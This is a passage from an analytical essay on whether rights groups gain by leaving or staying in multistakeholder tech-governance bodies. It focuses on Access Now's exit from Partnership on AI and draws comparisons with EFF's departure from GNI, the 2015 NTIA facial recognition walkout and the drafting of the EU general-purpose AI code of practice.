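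### Forty bodies in other industries

MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that began in a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, studied multistakeholder bodies for a decade. It published its conclusions in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* in July 2020, three months before Access Now left PAI. The study covers 40 international bodies that set standards, most of them in farming, forestry, mining and consumer goods. They include Fairtrade International, the Forest Stewardship Council and one technology body, the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which deals with government demands for censorship and surveillance. The researchers interviewed hundreds of people, observed meetings and analysed more than 1,500 pages of policies and procedures.

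Nearly all of the bodies that disclose who sits on their boards include both industry and civil society. Only 13% of these bodies include affected people, such as farm workers or communities living near mines, and none gives them a majority. The rest rely on advocacy groups to speak for affected people. A similar gap appeared in the bail dispute. The grassroots coalition against the tools, which included Black Lives Matter and a youth-led immigrant group, campaigned outside PAI. PAI recommended that current and former prisoners help oversee audits of the tools, but described the contributors to its own report as member organisations and experts.

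According to MSI Integrity, membership also wears civil-society groups down. To strengthen a standard, a group usually needs a majority or a consensus, which includes companies that would have to comply. A company that likes the existing rules only has to withhold its agreement. The groups must also agree on a position among themselves, despite their different aims and backgrounds. All this takes money, time and technical knowledge, which companies generally have more of, so delay tends to help whoever opposes a change. Meanwhile the groups remain listed as members, and the body can go on citing them.

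MSI Integrity thinks these bodies are perceived as legitimate because their members include potential watchdogs. More than three-quarters use words such as "sustainable", "fair" or "responsible" in their names or missions, and few outsiders have time to check what the standards require. Of eight prominent supply-chain bodies, only one required companies to pay workers a living wage by a fixed date. At least 16 of 23 national action plans on business and human rights mention these bodies. This does not show that pressure for legislation fell, because a government can mention a voluntary scheme and also legislate.

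The credibility that membership provides may not last either. MSI Integrity found that some civil-society groups had withdrawn, campaigners had begun to target the bodies themselves, and calls for public regulation were reviving.

MSI Integrity concluded that such bodies can be good places for learning, dialogue and building trust, but "should not be relied upon for the protection of human rights". Harvard International Human Rights Clinic's *Clinic-incubated org documents systemic failure of business and human rights tool* quotes MSI Integrity's director, Amelia Evans, as saying that they were probably "destined to fail". The evidence does not fully support that claim. Only five of the 20 oldest bodies had directly measured their effects on affected people in the previous five years, and outside research, mostly on farming and forestry, had mixed results. It would be safer to say that the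 bodies have not shown that they work, which is still a serious criticism after two or three decades.

Bennett Freeman replied on the blog of the Harvard International Human Rights Clinic that the aim had always been to "supplement, and not supplant" governments that could not or would not act. Freeman co-founded the GNI, led the process that created another of the 40 bodies, and sat on the early boards of two more, so he has both long experience with these bodies and an obvious interest in their reputation. Freeman and MSI Integrity both want binding law alongside voluntary standards, and differ mainly over how much the existing bodies can still achieve.

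The worry about legitimation remains whatever the founders intended, because a government can use a scheme meant to supplement the law as an excuse to postpone legislation. Outsiders can also overestimate the scope of a body's work. Freeman thinks the GNI's credibility has suffered because people believe it promotes free expression and privacy online in general, when it deals only with how companies respond to government demands.

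PAI was not among the 40 bodies. MSI Integrity chose bodies with some means of assuring the public that members comply, such as monitoring, reporting or a complaints procedure. PAI does not monitor compliance, so the findings about weak audits and remedies do not apply to it. It issues no certificates that a company could display without earning them, but it also carries out no inspections, so a company can go on mentioning its membership however it behaves.

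The findings about cost probably apply better, since Lyons told Congress that civil-society groups often took part unpaid. The findings about consensus apply only in part, because PAI can publish without its members' agreement. As Leibowicz points out, many of PAI's civil-society partners seek to work with industry to advance their own projects. They may consider it fair for the companies to gain some credibility in return.

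### Public trust and support for regulation

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether civil-society membership changes public trust in an AI body or later regulation, though some recent surveys offer indirect evidence. In most of the statistical models in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who trusted the industry more were less supportive of both mild and strict regulation. So if rights groups' membership made people trust companies more, support for binding law might fall. But this is a correlation, and it depended on whether the model also included perceived risks.

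*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers seven countries, found no significant association between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Respondents who judged hypothetical policies on average preferred government to private authority over AI, though Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation by companies. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites a 2020 American survey in which people had only low to moderate trust in governmental, corporate and multistakeholder institutions.

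All three works concern the general public, most of whom will never read a PAI report. Legislators and their staff would be a better group to test, because they are the audience for these reports and decide whether to write a law.

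## What leaving achieves

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a state can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. Managers have more reason to listen to complaints from people who might leave, but once those people have left, they may stop complaining.

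Hirschman developed the idea after observing Nigeria's railways. The railways performed badly, but there was no clamour for reform because the most disgruntled freight customers had switched to private truckers (Lowenstein 2025). Hirschman saw the same danger in state schools. The parents who care most about quality tend to be the first to move their children to private schools, and they are also best able to explain what is wrong. A school whose budget does not depend on them loses its best critics without gaining a financial reason to improve. He later acknowledged that exit can also encourage voice. In 1989, so many people left East Germany that others who wanted to stay protested in the streets.

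PAI is in a similar position to the school, because its nonprofit members pay no dues, so it loses no fees when one leaves. It does lose some credibility as a place where companies meet their critics. That might eventually cost it money, since philanthropic donors supply almost half its revenue and may care whether rights groups take part. But the donors would first have to hear about the departure and think it important. They could easily overlook one resignation from a body with about a hundred members, though probably not several well-known groups leaving together.

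Unlike freight customers, rights groups can go on complaining after they leave. In a later article, Hirschman wrote that people normally treat voice as a chore, though the American protests of 1970 had reminded him that it could be fulfilling in itself. For an advocacy group, criticising companies is part of the job. But when a group leaves PAI, the remaining members lose its arguments in meetings, where a company's staff might hear them before the company has settled on a policy.

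A member that wants concessions has to threaten to leave before it does. Access Now did not mention an earlier warning in its resignation letter, so it is unclear whether PAI had a chance to offer it anything. Its exit may still have made other members' threats to leave more believable.

### EFF and the Global Network Initiative

EFF had left a comparable body, the Global Network Initiative (GNI), seven years earlier. It had helped found the GNI in 2008, after two years of negotiations over its principles. The GNI arranged independent assessments of how companies such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo protected privacy and free expression. The work depended on companies speaking frankly to human rights experts in confidence.

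In 2013, leaked documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency showed that the companies had received secret government orders they could not discuss. EFF resigned on 10 October. In its resignation letter, EFF (2013) explained that it could no longer sign joint statements that relied on what companies told it about the security of their products. It also doubted that even independent auditors would find weaknesses that a government had introduced in secret.

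EFF left the GNI without accusing the companies of ignoring civil society. It recalled that in 2006 Yahoo had been caught giving the Chinese authorities data that led to a journalist's arrest, while Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. EFF wrote that internet companies had since become more aware of the risks of censorship and surveillance, and that many had begun to publish transparency reports. It credited much of this to initiatives like the GNI, and said it supported the groups that wanted to stay.

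EFF said it would not feel comfortable taking part until the United States had seriously reformed its surveillance programmes. Neither the GNI nor its member companies could deliver that, so the exit gave EFF little leverage over them. In an EFF press release, Jillian York, one of its directors, aimed her criticism at the US government and said its policies were damaging the world's confidence in American companies. The more certain benefit was to EFF's own reputation, because it stopped putting its name to assurances it could not check. The GNI continued after EFF left, and EFF planned to keep advising it and its companies from outside.

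### The 2015 facial recognition walkout

In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, began meetings on the commercial use of facial recognition. According to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, the goal was a voluntary but enforceable code of conduct. Sixteen months later, nine privacy advocates walked out together. They were EFF, the ACLU, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), five other consumer and privacy groups, and Alvaro Bedoya, who ran a privacy centre at Georgetown's law school.

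The advocates wanted companies to ask for consent before adding anyone to a facial recognition database. EFF reported that the companies at the talks would not agree to this even in the most extreme case the advocates could think of, in which a firm that people have never heard of identifies and tracks them as they walk down a public street. Illinois and Texas already required consent for commercial systems, so the demand was fairly modest. At least one company, Microsoft, supported asking people before a system recognised them, according to Biometric Update's *Privacy advocates pull out of U.S. facial recognition discussions*.

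The talks continued without the advocates, and after three more meetings the remaining participants agreed on a document in June 2016. Inside Privacy's *NTIA Multistakeholder Group Reaches Consensus on Best Practices for Commercial Use* describes it as three pages of voluntary guidelines, which recommend among other things that companies disclose how they collect, store and use facial data. NTIA had announced an enforceable code, but the participants produced best practices instead.

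The NTIA's privacy recommendations for commercial facial recognition did not ask companies to obtain consent. They "encouraged" companies to "consider" whether people had enrolled voluntarily. They also encouraged companies to let people control the sharing of their facial data, but only sharing with unaffiliated firms that did not already have it. They did not encourage companies to let people correct or delete the data. The Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) called the result a vindication of the decision to withdraw.

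That conclusion is only partly justified. The guidelines may have been so weak because nobody remained to argue for consumers, as EFF had feared when it left. If the advocates had stayed, they might have secured a right to delete data. But they had spent sixteen months asking for a consent requirement and had not won one even for strangers on a public street, so staying would probably not have achieved their main aim.

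The walkout did make it harder to present the document as a general agreement. NTIA recorded only that "a group of stakeholders" had reached consensus. A year after the advocates left, Inside Privacy and The National Law Review (2016) both mentioned their withdrawal when describing the guidelines. The Consumer Federation of America also used the document's weakness as an argument for legislation. The advocates had left together over one demand that outsiders could easily understand, which presumably helped people remember the dispute. Access Now left alone, for five reasons, some of which require familiarity with how PAI works.

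### PAI since the exit

Partnership on AI (PAI) listed about 140 partner organisations for 2025, up from 98 at the end of 2020. The 2025 list includes the ACLU, Article 19, WITNESS and two research institutes that study AI's effects on society, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society. It also still includes the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers had urged its director to leave PAI.

EFF and Human Rights Watch are no longer on PAI's list of members. Smith's *Partnership on AI Welcomes New Members, Including 14 Nonprofits* reported in 2017 that both had joined. Amnesty International, which had dropped off the list by the end of 2020, has not returned. The list does not include reasons for leaving, so it would be guesswork to say that these three followed Access Now. An organisation may leave in protest, but it may also leave because money is short or because the employee who dealt with PAI has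 moved on.

PAI has continued to attract new members. It added 13 partners in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, and announced another six in September 2026 and eight in October. If Access Now's departure hurt PAI's reputation, it did not stop PAI from recruiting. But rights groups may be less willing to join than they were. Five recruits that PAI announced recently included the law firm DLA Piper and the engineering consortium MLCommons, but no rights group like Access Now.

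Hirschman's worry about losing the best critics partly applies to PAI. Human Rights Watch had rejected pretrial risk assessment tools outright, and Access Now and Amnesty wanted to ban mass surveillance by facial recognition. If PAI took up either subject again, it would hear from fewer members with those views. The ACLU and Article 19 could still argue for them, though neither subject is among the research areas PAI now lists on its website.

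### Campaigning for bans

Access Now continued to campaign against biometric surveillance after it left PAI. It is one of 22 organisations that lead Reclaim Your Face, a European movement against biometric mass surveillance. Amnesty is a partner in the campaign. Article 19 also helps lead it and still belongs to PAI, so Access Now did not have to leave to take part.

The European Union later banned some of what the campaigners opposed. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build facial recognition databases. It also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and systems that use biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation.

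The rules for the police are looser. They generally may not use live facial recognition in public places, but they may do so to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or another serious threat to life, or to find suspects in serious crimes. The Act also lets them use facial recognition on recorded footage, subject to safeguards. This falls well short of the outright ban that Access Now demanded in its resignation letter.

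Access Now's exit deserves no particular credit for these rules. Access Now had called for red lines while it was a member of PAI, and many other organisations campaigned for them too.

### Between membership and exit

Civil-society groups have options besides full membership and resignation, and the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can be used for many different tasks) offers recent examples. The code sets out voluntary ways for companies to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission, rather than industry, organised the process, but the civil-society groups involved faced much the same decision about whether to take part. Thirteen experts chosen by the Commission began writing the code in September 2024, with comments from about a thousand participants.

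Civil society took part on poor terms. Its organisations made up only 11% of the participants, while industry made up nearly half, according to European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, found that model developers had their own workshops with the working-group chairs. Other participants submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute themselves in meetings, and many civil-society groups had only one or two people to follow the whole process. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 said civil society got a single workshop, at the end, where it was told that only minor changes were still possible.

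A Commission spokesperson said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had had the same opportunity to engage (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That claim is hard to reconcile with separate workshops for developers, even if the Commission had good practical reasons for them.

The third draft of the code, published in March 2025, made it largely optional for companies to assess risks to fundamental rights. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, walked out on 2 April. De La Feld (2025), in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*, quotes the group's director general as saying "We have not been heard". He complained that the code contained no concrete measure to protect access to reliable information.

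Other groups stayed and published their objections. Three PAI partners, Article 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Future Society, signed CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), an open letter to the Commission. The signatories acknowledged the chairs' efforts but wrote that "there has to be a limit to compromise", and warned that the code could legitimise leaving fundamental rights to companies' discretion. Anyone citing their participation as approval would have to ignore that letter. Staying also kept participants informed. At a final meeting on 3 July, the drafters said that they had deleted provisions on public transparency, and the signatories of a letter published by the European Writers' Council (2025) objected the next day.

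The final code, published on 10 July, was better than the third draft in some respects. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) called it more balanced and welcomed its broader approach to systemic risk, though WITNESS still thought the Commission had put companies' interests first. The European Partnership for Democracy found the passages on democracy too vague. The drafters had heard from the groups that stayed and from one that left, and the members of the European Parliament who negotiated the AI Act had also protested, so the improvements do not prove that staying works better than leaving.

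The companies probably had the most effective threat of exit. Meta's chief lobbyist said it would not sign the code without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One civil-society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that a voluntary code would be nearly useless if the largest developers refused to sign it, so the drafters had a strong reason to make concessions to keep them. Meta still declined to sign. The absence of Reporters Without Borders did not stop the drafters from publishing the code.

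Another representative said that if the remaining civil society participants stayed, the organisers could use them as a rubber stamp, but if they left, the code's minimum requirements might end up even weaker. That risk is greater for a code tied to binding law than for PAI's guidance, which companies may ignore. A rights group therefore gives up less by leaving PAI than by leaving a process like this one.

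A group can also work only on the projects that matter to it. WITNESS, for example, submitted detailed amendments to the draft of a later EU code on labelling AI-generated content. It asked the drafters to acknowledge privacy concerns in the measure most companies would use, as they already had in two others. PAI consults outside experts as well as partners, so a group could work with it in the same way without being listed as a member.

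Members who stay can set conditions or a time limit. These work best if the companies can meet them and outsiders can tell whether they have. The companies could not meet EFF's condition for returning to the GNI, because only the US government could. In the 2015 talks, the companies could have accepted the demand for consent, and outsiders could tell that they had not. Their refusal gave the advocates a clear reason to leave. Access Now's complaint that companies did not consult civil society systematically could have become a similar condition. When Lyons said in October 2020 that she hoped for results over the following year, any rights group still in PAI could have asked PAI's member companies to begin regular consultations within that year, and announced that it would leave if they did not.
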